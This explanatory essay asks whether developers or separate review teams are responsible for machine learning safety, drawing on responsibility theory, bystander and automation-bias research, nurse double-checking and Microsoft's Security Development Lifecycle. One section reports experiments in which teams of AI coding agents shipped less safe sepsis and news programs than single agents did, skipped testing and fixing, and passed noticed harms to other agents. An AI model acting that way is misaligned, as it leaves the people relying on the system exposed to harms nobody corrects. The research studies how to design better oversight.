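# Who is responsible for the ethics and safety of machine learning systems: developers or separate review teams

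## Developers, reviewers and the kinds of responsibility they hold

A machine learning system is a program that learns a task from examples instead of following written rules. Companies use such systems to rank job applicants, read medical scans and answer questions, but the systems can also treat one group of people worse than another, leak private data or help someone plan an attack. Companies that build them commonly split the work of preventing harm between developers and review teams. Developers are the people who design, train, code or ship a system, including researchers and product engineers. Review teams are staff outside the development team who judge a system's ethical, safety, security or privacy risks. Because of this split, preventing a harm may not be the job of the people whose choices can cause it.

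### Four senses of "responsible"

Arguments about who is responsible for an AI system easily become confused because "responsible" can describe several relations between a person and a harm. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) sorts these relations with a scheme that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. A person can have caused an outcome, hold a role with duties attached, be liable in law, or be morally responsible. The paper then splits moral responsibility in two, since someone can be the author of an outcome, and so owe others their reasons, without deserving blame for it. Setting aside legal liability, which is a subject of its own, leaves four senses that matter inside a company.

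A person *caused* an outcome if what they did helped produce it, even if other things mattered more. A person has the *task* of preventing it if prevention is part of their job. A person is *answerable* for it if others can rightly demand an explanation. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition, which adds that the demand comes from a body entitled to question the answer, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. A person *deserves blame* if they helped cause the outcome, could have acted otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result, and fell short of a duty or of the care people ordinarily owe one another.

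Goetze (2022) argues in *Mind the Gap* that computing professionals must take responsibility for the systems they design and answer for the harm those systems cause, even when they are not to blame for it.

A company can hand over the task by changing a job description, but the other three senses of responsibility are harder to transfer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) retells an old case from the computer ethicist Donald Gotterbarn that illustrates this. A programmer was assigned to write code to raise and lower an X-ray device on a pole. The code did that but made no allowance for a person underneath. When a technician set the device to tabletop height with a patient still on the table, it crushed the patient.

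Suppose the manufacturer had also employed a safety reviewer, who passed the code. The programmer would still have written the instructions that moved the device, and would still be the person best placed to explain why they included no check for an obstacle. The reviewer would have to explain why they approved the code without one. Blame is harder to assign, because a programmer who pointed out the hazard and relied on a competent reviewer to deal with it deserves much less of it than one who never thought about patients at all. Delegation can therefore reduce blame, sometimes by a lot, but it cannot cancel it by itself, because the ordinary standard of care that Porter and colleagues describe applies whether or not anyone has written it into a role.

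A developer disowns a harm by acknowledging that it is possible while treating its prevention as someone else's job. Even if prevention is someone else's job, the developer may be wrong to conclude that the harm is none of their concern.

### The problem of many hands

Even when the senses of responsibility are kept apart, it can be very hard to say who is responsible in which sense for a particular harm. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper "Accountability in a Computerized Society" calls this difficulty the problem of many hands. So many people contribute to a computer system that no one can easily hold any of them to account for what it does. Nissenbaum started from a standard analysis on which a person is to blame for a harm when they caused it and were at fault in doing so. In large projects, different people tend to meet these two conditions. The most visible causes of an accident,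 Nissenbaum wrote, often "do not converge with its locus of decision making".

Cooper, Nissenbaum and colleagues describe four levels at which this happens. Software comes from organisations in which no single person makes all the development decisions. Within the organisation, separate groups write separate modules. The finished program depends on other programs, which may be unreliable, and it runs on hardware whose failures can be hard to tell apart from faults in the code.

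The standard example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Investigators found software errors, poor testing, a confusing interface, exaggerated claims of reliability and weak follow-up of accident reports. They concluded that it was hard to blame any one person, because no single failing would necessarily have been fatal on its own.

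Nissenbaum worried that nobody would step forward to answer; she did not argue that nobody is at fault. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguished accountability from liability. The search for a liable party ends once someone has been found to pay, and everyone else is excused, whereas accountability applies to all who were involved. A review team can add to the people who must answer for a system, or it can become the one group that everyone else blames.

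Machine learning adds to the number of people who shape a system. Cooper and colleagues follow a model from the people who decide what it should learn, through those who design and train it, to those who monitor it in use. A bias can enter with the choice of data and grow at a later stage under different staff. Many developers also start from a general-purpose model trained by another company, so some of the people who shaped the system work outside their organization.

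The problem also arises between professions. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (Schiff, Rakova et al., 2020) describes engineers who see their duty as the quality and safety of one product, and who may expect managers, liability officers or social responsibility staff to consider wider harms. Managers, however, may see their duty as producing revenue, and the ethicists the company brings in to consider those harms may be outside advisers with no real say. Each of these views is reasonable enough on its own, but together they leave nobody with both the job and the power to address the wider harms.

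### Four ways to divide the work

A company can give a review team control of a *release gate*, a point at which a system cannot ship until a named person or body approves it. Microsoft's Final Security Review is a well-known example from software security. A gate gives reviewers power over developers who want to ship, but how much power depends on who can overrule the reviewers. Companies are often vague about this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) examined twelve AI companies' published policies on catastrophic risk and found it unclear who held the final decision or a veto.

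A review team can instead have a purely advisory role. Developers or their managers still make the decision, and in principle they cannot say afterwards that someone else made it. But they can also ignore the advice or not ask for it.

Both kinds of review team depend on what developers tell them. Reviewers who work from documents and demonstrations see what the developers choose to show them. One remedy is an *embedded specialist*, an ethics, safety or security expert who works inside the development team, hears about choices while they are still easy to change, and can run tests on the actual data. This arrangement reduces independence, because the specialist may share the team's deadline and manager.

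In *self-assessment*, the development team completes a risk review of its own system. Nobody knows the system better, and the arrangement costs little, but team members have to report problems that will delay their own release. Porter and colleagues use a very similar case as an example of a badly assigned role. They argue that an engineer should not have the task of delivering on time if it conflicts with the duty to make the product acceptably safe.

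Companies mix these arrangements. Developers may send their self-assessment to a review team, which may have the power to block some products but only advise on others.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large firms have a standard way of combining these responsibilities, which risk managers call the three lines of defence. The first line is the people who run the business, who create the risk and manage it day to day. The second is risk and compliance staff, who supply expertise, monitor how the business handles its risks and challenge it where they think it falls short. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors, independently of management.

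The governance researcher Jonas Schuett lists several proposals to use the three lines of defense model for AI: a short passage by Nunn (2020) on discrimination risks, a 2021 blog post from the consultancy PwC, work by the Institute of Internal Auditors, and a playbook from the US standards agency NIST. Schuett's own *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) was the first detailed proposal for AI companies. It puts research leads and product managers in the line that owns the risk, with technology or science chiefs above them. Risk, legal and compliance staff support and challenge them. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) maps the lines in much the same way. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) details the auditors' role, which would include checking whether release gates and the powers to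 override them work.

European rules now include a similar arrangement. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Its safety and security chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that pose large-scale risks. The chapter presumes that a three-part division of responsibility is sufficient. Executives who run research or product development are responsible for the risks of their models. A different executive, who must not also run those activities, supports and monitors them. An audit chief or similar officer assures the board that the whole process is adequate.

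In both schemes, the people who create a risk remain responsible for it, and reviewers help and challenge them without taking over that responsibility. Schuett counts a legal team as oversight only if it has no decision power, and groups a legal team that decides on compliance with the people responsible for the risk. By that reasoning, a review team that can block a release has taken on part of the developers' job, which is what critics of separate review fear.

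Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines reduce risk, despite their popularity, and reports a common complaint that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". By late 2025, AI companies had committed to little of the structure. Stelling and colleagues scored seven of the twelve company policies at zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. These scores measure written commitments, and practice may be better or worse.

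### A model that ranks job applicants

A company that builds a model to rank job applicants for its own recruiters has five tasks that affect whether the model treats people fairly. Someone must choose what the model predicts, such as how closely applicants resemble past hires or how well they will perform after a year in the job. Someone must test whether it makes more mistakes about one group than another. Someone must set the rank below which recruiters never see an application. Someone must approve the release, and someone must monitor the results afterwards. These tasks could plausibly be allocated as follows.

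| Task | Review team with a release gate | Review team that only advises | Embedded specialist | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what the model predicts | Developers; reviewers see the choice once the model exists | Developers; reviewers comment if asked | Developers and specialist, at the start | Developers |
| Testing error rates by group | Reviewers, or developers on reviewers' orders | Developers, if they take the advice | Specialist, with developers | Developers |
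| Setting the cut-off | Developers propose; reviewers check the proposed value | Developers or recruiters | Developers, with specialist | Developers or recruiters |
| Approving release | Review team | Head of product | Head of product | Developers' own manager |
| Monitoring | Often unassigned after approval | Developers, if anyone | Specialist, while still on the team | Developers, if they have time |

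Gaps in responsibility occur mostly when work passes from one group to another. For example, developers may treat the choice of what to predict as part of the recruiters' request, while reviewers who first see the model when it is finished may treat that choice as settled, because changing it would mean retraining the model. If past managers favoured men, a model that predicts past hiring will learn to favour them too, even though no one decided that it should.

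Some testing can be missed because two teams each assume the other is doing it, a problem Schuett describes for risks in general. For example, the developers measure overall accuracy and leave the comparison between groups to the reviewers, but the reviewers read a report headed "testing" and assume it is complete.

The cut-off is the easiest to overlook, because it can change without anyone touching the model. Suppose 200 men and 50 women among the applicants could do the job well. At review, the company plans to show recruiters the model's top 500 applications. This leaves out 20 of the capable men (10%) and 6 of the capable women (12%), and the review team approves it. Some months later the recruiters, short of time, ask for only the top 100, which leaves out 130 of the capable men (65%) and 40 of the capable women (80%). The gap between men and women has grown from 2 percentage points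 to 15. The developers still have an approval on file, but the reviewers gave it for a different cut-off, and the recruiters think they have just adjusted a setting.

Monitoring would catch this if someone were responsible for it. Reviewers who can block a release have often moved on to the next one, and so have the developers. An embedded specialist might notice, unless the company has moved the specialist to a new team. Self-assessment can also fail at approval, because if the manager signs the form without reading it, nobody has judged the answers. Internal audit would perform none of the five tasks, but it would ask who is responsible for each one and tell the board when there is no clear answer.

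### Two opposed claims

Some argue that separate reviewers let developers disown responsibility for harm. Developers can treat fairness or safety as the review team's job, check less carefully themselves, and take approval as proof that nothing is wrong. The underlying tendency, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility, is for each person to do less when others could also act. If the argument is right, a company that adds reviewers gets less protection than it pays for, and could even end up with less than it had before.

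The opposing claim is that developers left to themselves will not check their own work. They have deadlines, they want their system to succeed, and many have no training in the harms at issue. Schuett summarises a similar objection from critics of the three lines in banking, who say that people in the business have historically had reason to put profits first when they had to choose between making profits and reducing risks. On this view, there is no point in worrying that reviewers will weaken developers' sense of duty, because that sense would not have delayed a launch anyway.

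The two claims can both be true, and then the dispute is over which loss is larger. Each can be checked by counting the group tests that developers at the company in the example run themselves, before and after it adds a review team. The count should fall afterward if the claim about disowning is right, and developers should have been running hardly any tests beforehand if the claim about self-checking is right.

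## Experiments on whether a second checker makes the first less careful

Suppose developers catch 80% of the faults in a system before release, so 20% ship. If the company adds a reviewer who catches half of what the developers miss, only 10% ship. But if the developers are less careful because they know someone will check after them, and catch only 50%, the reviewer still catches half of the rest and 25% ship, which is worse than having no reviewer.

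If developers catch a share *d* of the faults and the reviewer catches a share *r* of what remains, the share that ships is (1 − *d*)(1 − *r*). Adding the reviewer does harm if this exceeds 1 − *d*₀, where *d*₀ is the share developers caught before. The break-even point is *d* = 1 − (1 − *d*₀)/(1 − *r*), or 60% in the example. The reviewer in the example catches half of the remaining faults, so more faults ship only if developers miss more than twice as many as before. A reviewer who catches at least as large a share as the developers used to cannot increase the share that ships, even if the developers stop checking entirely.

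The formula assumes that the two checks fail independently, so the reviewer is as likely to catch a fault the developers missed as any other fault. This is often too optimistic, because a reviewer who uses the developers' test data will tend to miss the same faults. Such a reviewer, working alone, might find 50 faults out of 100 but only 5 of the 20 that the developers miss, so 15 ship instead of 10. The assumption can also be too pessimistic, because the extra faults that developers miss when they relax are probably easy ones. If they miss 30 easy faults as well as the 20 hard ones, and the reviewer catches 27 of the easy faults and 10 of the hard ones, 13 ship, compared with 20 if there were no reviewer.

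### Sagan's argument about guards

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a well-known version of the argument in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After the September 11 attacks in 2001, experts urged the US Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities. Sagan warned that this could increase the risk it was supposed to reduce. An extra guard might be working for the attackers. Guards who know that others are on duty may do less themselves, which Sagan called social shirking. People who feel safer may also take more risks, as a developer might by shipping a bolder feature because a review team will look at it.

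Sagan illustrated shirking with made-up numbers, and the nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn showed how much the result depends on them. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) describes Sagan's model, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn tried milder rules, in which each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15% or 5% of its current level. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, assuming they succeed or fail independently.

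| Guards | Each addition subtracts 15 points | Each addition removes 15% of what is left | Each addition removes 5% of what is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn thought Sagan's rule was implausible because many facilities employ large numbers of guards, and the people who secure those facilities evidently do not believe that protection collapses at six guards. But no public data showed how much guards shirk, so nobody could say which column was closest to the truth.

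Even under Sagan's rule, the second guard helps. A company that adds one review team to its developers is in a similar position. If the developers' catch rate falls from 75% to 60%, the company still catches more problems overall as long as the reviewers catch more than about 38% of those the developers miss. Sagan's argument is more worrying for a company that keeps adding layers of approval.

Bunn also described how adding guards could make each one try harder. Guards at some American plants said they would probably run from a serious attack because they were hopelessly outgunned. With more colleagues, they might stay and fight. Similarly, a developer who expects to lose an argument about delaying a launch may not look for reasons to delay it, but may look harder if a review team would back them up.

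Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested Sagan's reasoning by simulating a site that keeps hiring guards. Shirking alone made the extra guards less useful but didn't make the site less secure. Security fell only when infiltrators could get in among the new recruits, and shirking then made it fall further. Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation partly because real data on security are so hard to get, but a simulation cannot supply those missing data.

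Real accidents are difficult to interpret too. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Don Norman cites NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews of it, and Norman suspects that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the fault. He may be right, but if the reviewers all relied on the same drawings, they could each have worked hard and still missed it.

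### People who know that someone else could act

In 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané published the classic experiment on diffusion of responsibility. Each student sat alone in a room and talked with others over an intercom. One of the speakers, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62% of those who thought there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

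These numbers imply that the person having the seizure would have been about as likely to get help with two or five listeners as with one, though they are usually quoted as a warning about crowds. By the formula for two checkers, if two listeners each have a 62% chance of going for help, the chance that at least one goes is 86%. With five listeners at 31% each, it is 84%. Diffusion of responsibility cancelled the benefit of having more people but did no further harm.

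In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues published a meta-analysis of this research, covering more than 7,700 participants. They confirmed that people help less when others are present, but found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. This exception offers little reassurance about machine learning systems, because their faults rarely look like emergencies to the person writing the code.

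The psychologist Linda Skitka studied checking, as distinct from helping, more directly in work for NASA. In the first experiment she reports in *Automation*, 80 students flew simulated flights in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended what to do. The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these six, while students without it missed 0.18.

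The experimenters had told the students with the aid that it could fail and that their gauges were always right, and on average these students thought the aid less reliable than it was. Even so, they followed it an average of 3.92 of the six times it gave wrong advice. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

Overall, though, the students with the aid did better, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. They got about 11 more events right among the 88 that the aid handled properly, and about 6 fewer among the 12 that it got wrong. The second checker did make the first less careful here, but it was still worth having. It might not have been if the aid had failed more often. The order of checks also differs from a company's, because the students received the aid's output before they had to act, whereas a review team normally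 looks at a system after the developers have done their own checks.

In Skitka's second experiment, 48 students worked alone with the aid and 96 worked in pairs, with both members responsible for watching the instruments. The pairs made no fewer errors than the individuals. Diffusion of responsibility could explain this, but so could distraction, because the second member also had multiplication problems to do. Reviewers who handle many systems at once are similarly distracted.

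Students told that they *must* verify the aid's advice followed wrong advice about as often as those told only that they *could*. A third group, taught about the tendency to rely too much on such aids, followed wrong advice 2.59 times out of six on average, compared with 3.84 for students given the ordinary training. But this group missed as many unannounced events as the others.

### Nurses who check each other's medicines

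Hospitals have used second checkers for decades. Two nurses verify the patient, the drug and the dose before a high-risk medicine is given. If two checks are reliably better than one, the benefit should be visible in hospitals.

*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports that a systematic review by Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer errors than single-checking. Most of the studies they compared had not defined independent double-checking or measured whether nurses did it. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses* describes the same review as finding that double-checking "is not an effective intervention", which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports, because insufficient evidence of a benefit does not show that there is none.

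*Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital in Victoria that let one nurse check medicines that had previously required two. Over seven months staff reported four administration errors, compared with five in the same months of the year before. With so few errors, the comparison could easily have missed a large improvement or deterioration. Some results are more favourable to double-checking. The intensive-care study that cites Koyama and colleagues attributes a 30% lower risk of omitted doses to it.

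Part of the trouble is that the second check is often skipped or only confirms the first answer. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* distinguishes a nurse who works out the answer independently from one who confirms an answer already heard from a colleague, though both produce the same two signatures. Nurses skip checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, or a belief that the risk is low. In a hospital simulation, *Opioid Room of Horrors*, participants performed a median of one of seven double-check steps, although they found or avoided six of eight planted errors and hazards.

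The nursing evidence does not establish that the first nurse becomes less careful, because there are other reasons two nurses might catch no more errors than one. The first may have relaxed, but the second may also have copied the first or never done the check. A company would need a different remedy for each of these problems. A review team that reads the developers' summary of their test results and agrees with it will add little, however hard the developers work, because it is confirming an answer it has already been given.

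### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can repeat a project dozens of times with AI agents (language models that write and run code on their own) and read everything the agents wrote, which they cannot do with staff. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at reaching business goals but followed ethical standards less well, even though every agent ran on a model trained to follow them.

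Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tried to find out why. They used five of Anthropic's Claude models and, for their main experiments, two programming tasks that set safety against money. In the first, agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and the budget was enough to treat only 14. In the second task, agents built a news recommender to attract views while keeping misinformation to 5% of its list, but the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

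Either a single agent built the whole program, or a manager agent divided it into eight modules and gave one to each of eight coding agents. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model. On the sepsis task, teams caught a smaller share of cases than single agents did, by 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. On the recommender, the gap was 3 points with Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 with the other models. Mythos Preview thus had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other, so a company could not have predicted how a team would behave by testing one agent or by testing a team on a different task.

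To measure diffusion of responsibility, the researchers had a Claude model read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the complete program on real data, noticed harmful results and tried to fix them. The model also recorded when an agent agreed that a harm needed fixing but said that another agent should do it. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the program this way, notice harmful results or try to fix them.

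On the sepsis task, single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, averaged across the models. Adjusting for differences in testing, noticing and fixing reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of it. Most of the reduction came from attempts to fix. On the recommender task, where agents seldom noticed any harm, the same adjustment accounted for only 16% of the gap, and that figure was not statistically significant. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that neither percentage is a causal estimate, because they assigned the team structures at random but only observed what the agents then did.

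They then tried several ways to close the gap. The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points, with the single agent for comparison.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

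The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any file. On the sepsis task, having a lead brought testing, noticing and fixing back to roughly the level of a single agent, and those behaviours accounted for 76% of the gain. The specification, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, set out what a safe program had to do. It hardly changed how often agents tested the program, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made each coder choose more cautiously within their own module. The combination was the most reliable because the two measures work in different ways. The lead alone barely improved the recommender on average.

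Group chat let agents raise problems but made no one responsible for solving them. Its effect on the sepsis task ranged from a gain of 54 points with Mythos Preview to a loss of 3 with Opus 4.6.

The results on review bear most directly on companies, because a coder could not finish a module until a reviewer approved it, much like a small release gate. The researchers tried a separate reviewer for each coder, coders who reviewed one another, and a manager who reviewed everything. They then repeated all three with instructions to test the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap. Reviewers could ask for changes, but unlike the safety lead, they were not responsible for the finished program and could not repair it themselves.

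The researchers also told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program and should fix any problem they saw. On the sepsis task, this did not close the gap either. One agent named as responsible did better than eight who all had the same duty, so the results don't support simply making all developers responsible instead.

However, the experiment does not quite test whether a second checker makes the first careless, because each coder in a team had a narrower job than the single agent from the start, and developers train these models to stay within their assigned jobs. The results are stronger evidence about harms that no one treats as their job, like the faults in the hiring model that each group thought were another group's concern.

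### Engineers with careers and deadlines

Diffusion of responsibility should be weaker among developers than among bystanders, if being answerable makes people more careful. Developers have a job description, colleagues who will remember what they did, and software that records who wrote each line, while bystanders have no assigned duty and will probably never see one another again.

The evidence that accountability makes people more careful when they use an automated aid is mixed. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that people made fewer errors with such an aid when the experimenters held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a later experiment with 52 students, in which a less reliable aid led to more errors in identifying targets,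 but not among students who had to account for their performance. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on professional pilots made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but careful pilots may just be more likely to say they feel accountable.

The pilots are a better guide to engineers than the students are, because pilots and engineers are both professionals who already answer for their work. One more demand for an explanation may therefore change little. *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), a volume from the US National Academies, points out that accountability can push people towards self-criticism or self-justification, depending on the audience. Developers may learn to write what they know a review team likes to read.

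Deadlines probably make the problem worse. Skitka's students gained nothing by neglecting their gauges, whereas a developer who leaves the fairness tests to the review team finishes sooner and may have moved to another project by the time anyone discovers a fault. Nurses have a correct dose to compare with the label, but people may disagree about what counts as a fault in a hiring model, so it is easier for a developer to believe that someone else is better placed to judge. Some AI staff in interview studies reason this way, though interviews cannot establish what they would have done if there had been no one else.

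Larissa Braz and colleagues reported in 2022 on an experiment in code review, the practice of programmers reading one another's changes before release. The study had 150 participants, and asking reviewers to focus on security made them about eight times as likely to find a vulnerability. Giving them a security checklist brought no significant further improvement. Many participants apparently had the skill to find the flaw but did not treat looking for it as part of the task until asked. This supports the claim that developers left to themselves do not check, and suggests that the remedy can take little effort. But the participants were reviewing a short piece of code for a study, where finding a flaw could not delay a launch, and Braz and colleagues did not vary whether another checker would follow.

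Bunn proposed using mock attacks to find out how guards behave in forces of different sizes. A software company could similarly plant known faults in the systems of several teams. It would tell half the teams, chosen at random, that a reviewer will check their work, then count the planted faults each team finds before handing its work over. The difference between the two halves would show how much *d* falls when a team expects a reviewer.

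## Microsoft's Security Development Lifecycle

In 2002 Microsoft made security part of its developers' jobs, while keeping a separate team to review their work before release. Thousands of people changed how they worked within a few months and there was no control group, so the results are harder to interpret than those of an experiment. Unlike most of the experiments on added checkers, though, this case involved professional engineers working on their own products, with real launches that could be delayed.

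### The Gates memo and the halt

In his 2010 talk *The Security Development Lifecycle*, Microsoft security director Steve Lipner said the company's Secure Windows Initiative began with three program managers reviewing Windows. It grew into a team that helped development groups secure their own features. Michael Howard, a member of the team, recalled in a 2022 Microsoft collection that this worked well but "simply wasn't scalable". Developers kept asking the same questions, so Howard and his colleague David LeBlanc wrote a book to answer them.

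In 2001 two worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft's products. On 15 January 2002 Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, emailed all full-time staff a memo on "Trustworthy Computing". Gates wrote that when staff had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security". He wanted customers to rely on computers as they rely on electricity, and he listed availability, security and privacy as parts of that goal.

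The Register's *MS' highest priority must be security* (2002) suspected "another PR smokescreen", because Gates's example of good security work was a change to Outlook that Microsoft had made only after years of public humiliation. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) raised the more lasting problem that progress towards trustworthiness is hard to judge, unlike progress towards a performance goal or a list of features.

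In late 2001, before the memo, the team building .NET, Microsoft's new programming platform, had stopped all other work to look for security flaws. Security director Glenn Pittaway recalled in SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle* that doing the same for Windows seemed ridiculous at first, because Windows was a "9,000-person supertanker".

Microsoft did it anyway, as Lipner explained later that year in Stevenson's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*. In the last week of January, about four people trained all 8,500 Windows contributors in ten sessions, filling a conference room each time. From 1 February, the contributors worked only on security. They began by listing the ways someone could attack each part of Windows, then read the code, attacked it themselves and looked for features they could switch off. By the end of March they knew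 which design changes they needed and had started the repairs, which they finished during normal development. Soon afterwards, the teams behind SQL Server, Exchange, Office and other products each paused normal development for one to two months.

Microsoft also built a database recording which developer signed off each file in Windows. This reduces the problem of many hands for flaws within a single file, because a manager can ask one person why the flaw got through. It helps less with flaws that arise from how two files or systems interact, since each developer may have signed off a part that was fine on its own.

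The halt was expensive. Microsoft's *When It Comes to Protection from Vulnerabilities, Process Trumps "Many Eyes"* puts the cost of training more than 13,000 Windows employees at over $200 million, and Howard told Network World that security issues had delayed Windows Server 2003 by nine months. The developers checked their own work so thoroughly partly because their managers had moved the deadline, paid for the training and forbidden them to do anything else. The episode therefore doesn't refute the claim that developers left to themselves will not check their work.

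### The lifecycle, phase by phase

Because a company cannot stop work every time it wants safer software, Microsoft spread the activities of the halt throughout a product's development and called the result the Security Development Lifecycle. It launched the lifecycle in July 2004, according to Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) explains how it worked.

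The lifecycle was becoming compulsory for any software that handled personal information, connected to a network or was meant for organisations. *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* (Naraine, 2005) reported that such software made up about 90% of the company's products. Engineers on those products had to take security training every year. Lipner and Howard thought this essential because even graduates who had studied security were more likely to know about encryption algorithms than about the coding mistakes that attackers exploit.

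When a team starts planning a product, it asks the central security team for a security advisor, known inside Microsoft as a "security buddy". The advisor reviews the team's plans, tells the team which security milestones it must meet, and warns its managers if the security work falls behind. The same advisor stays with the product until release. The role is close to that of an embedded specialist, but the advisor belongs to the central team and so does not depend on the product's managers for a job.

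During design, the developers write a *threat model* for each component, a structured list of what an attacker could do to it and how the developers will counter each attack. They identify what the component must protect and every interface through which someone could reach it, and they estimate how likely each threat is to do harm. For example, a program that previews email attachments must protect the user's files, and an attacker could reach it through an attachment. One threat is an attachment built to take over the program, which the developers might counter by running the program without access to the user's files.

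They also measure the *attack surface*, the parts of the software an attacker can reach, and switch off by default anything most users don't need. A team can set itself extra conditions for release, such as requiring that every flaw outsiders report in the old version during some period before release is already absent from the new one.

Developers follow coding standards that rule out risky constructions, such as those that let a program write past the end of its reserved memory. Scanning tools check the code for such mistakes, and fuzzing tools feed the program malformed input to test whether it breaks. Because the tools miss some errors, trained developers then read the code, using the threat model to decide which parts need the most attention.

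Once the product is complete enough for outside users to try, its developers hold a *security push*, a shorter version of the 2002 halt. They review and test the code again, including unchanged code from earlier versions. The timing was originally an accident, because Windows Server 2003 had reached this stage when the halt began. Microsoft kept the timing because developers could then examine the version that customers would get.

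The central team carries out the *Final Security Review* two to six months before the software is finished. The product team fills in a questionnaire, and a member of the central team interviews them. Reviewers check whether the software can withstand attacks recently reported against similar products, and for major versions they also try to break into it themselves.

The reviewers must also re-examine every bug that the developers first labelled a security problem and later decided was harmless. A developer with a deadline has a reason to conclude that a bug doesn't matter, and a reviewer who saw only the final list of security bugs wouldn't know that the developer had changed their mind.

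After release, staff investigate each flaw that outsiders report and ask how it was missed. Lipner told eWeek in 2005 that staff carried out a "mini security push" on the surrounding code to find similar flaws, and wrote a lessons-learned document for every security update. These lessons could lead to changes in the tools, the training or the lifecycle itself.

### A small central team

Microsoft deliberately kept the central team small compared with its engineering staff. Lipner and Howard wanted product teams to keep the responsibility and resources for security, so advisors were to "help the product team solve its own problems." If the advisors had fixed the flaws themselves, developers could reasonably have concluded that fixing them was the advisors' job.

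The main reason for this arrangement seems to have been that a few specialists could not read all of Microsoft's code, as the Secure Windows Initiative had already discovered. David Weston, who started at Microsoft as a penetration tester (someone who tries to break into software to find its weaknesses), wrote in the 2022 collection that he had once expected a company to get security by hiring more and more security engineers. He came to think there would never be enough of them, and that good security was a by-product of good engineering.

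Lipner and Howard wrote that if the final review's penetration test turned up many flaws, the earlier phases had not worked, and the team should go back and repeat them instead of fixing only the flaws it found. Lipner made the same point at a conference in 2004. *Review of the 20th Annual Computer Security Applications Conference* (Epstein, 2004) records his view that the review near the end confirms that everything went well and is "not when things start getting looked at".

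This rule gives a company some protection against developers who take less care because a reviewer will check their work. If reviewers catch half of the faults that developers miss, then out of 100 faults they find 10 when developers catch 80, and 25 when developers catch only 50. Management can see the longer list and ask the developers why it grew. The length of the list is a reliable signal only while *r*, the share of missed faults that reviewers catch, stays steady, because a short list can also come from reviewers who did not look hard.

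Lipner and Howard wrote that the review was meant to give the product team and top management an overall picture of how well the software would withstand attack, not just a pass or fail. This suggests that managers could still weigh the findings against other considerations before shipping. But the review of Windows Server 2003 significantly changed which features were on by default.

The central team agreed that threat modelling was the most valuable part of the lifecycle, though Lipner and Howard acknowledged that this was opinion. They argued that bug counts understate its value because a good threat model stops developers from creating bugs. At the 2004 conference, Lipner named threat modelling and automated code analysis, both done by developers, as the best uses of a limited budget.

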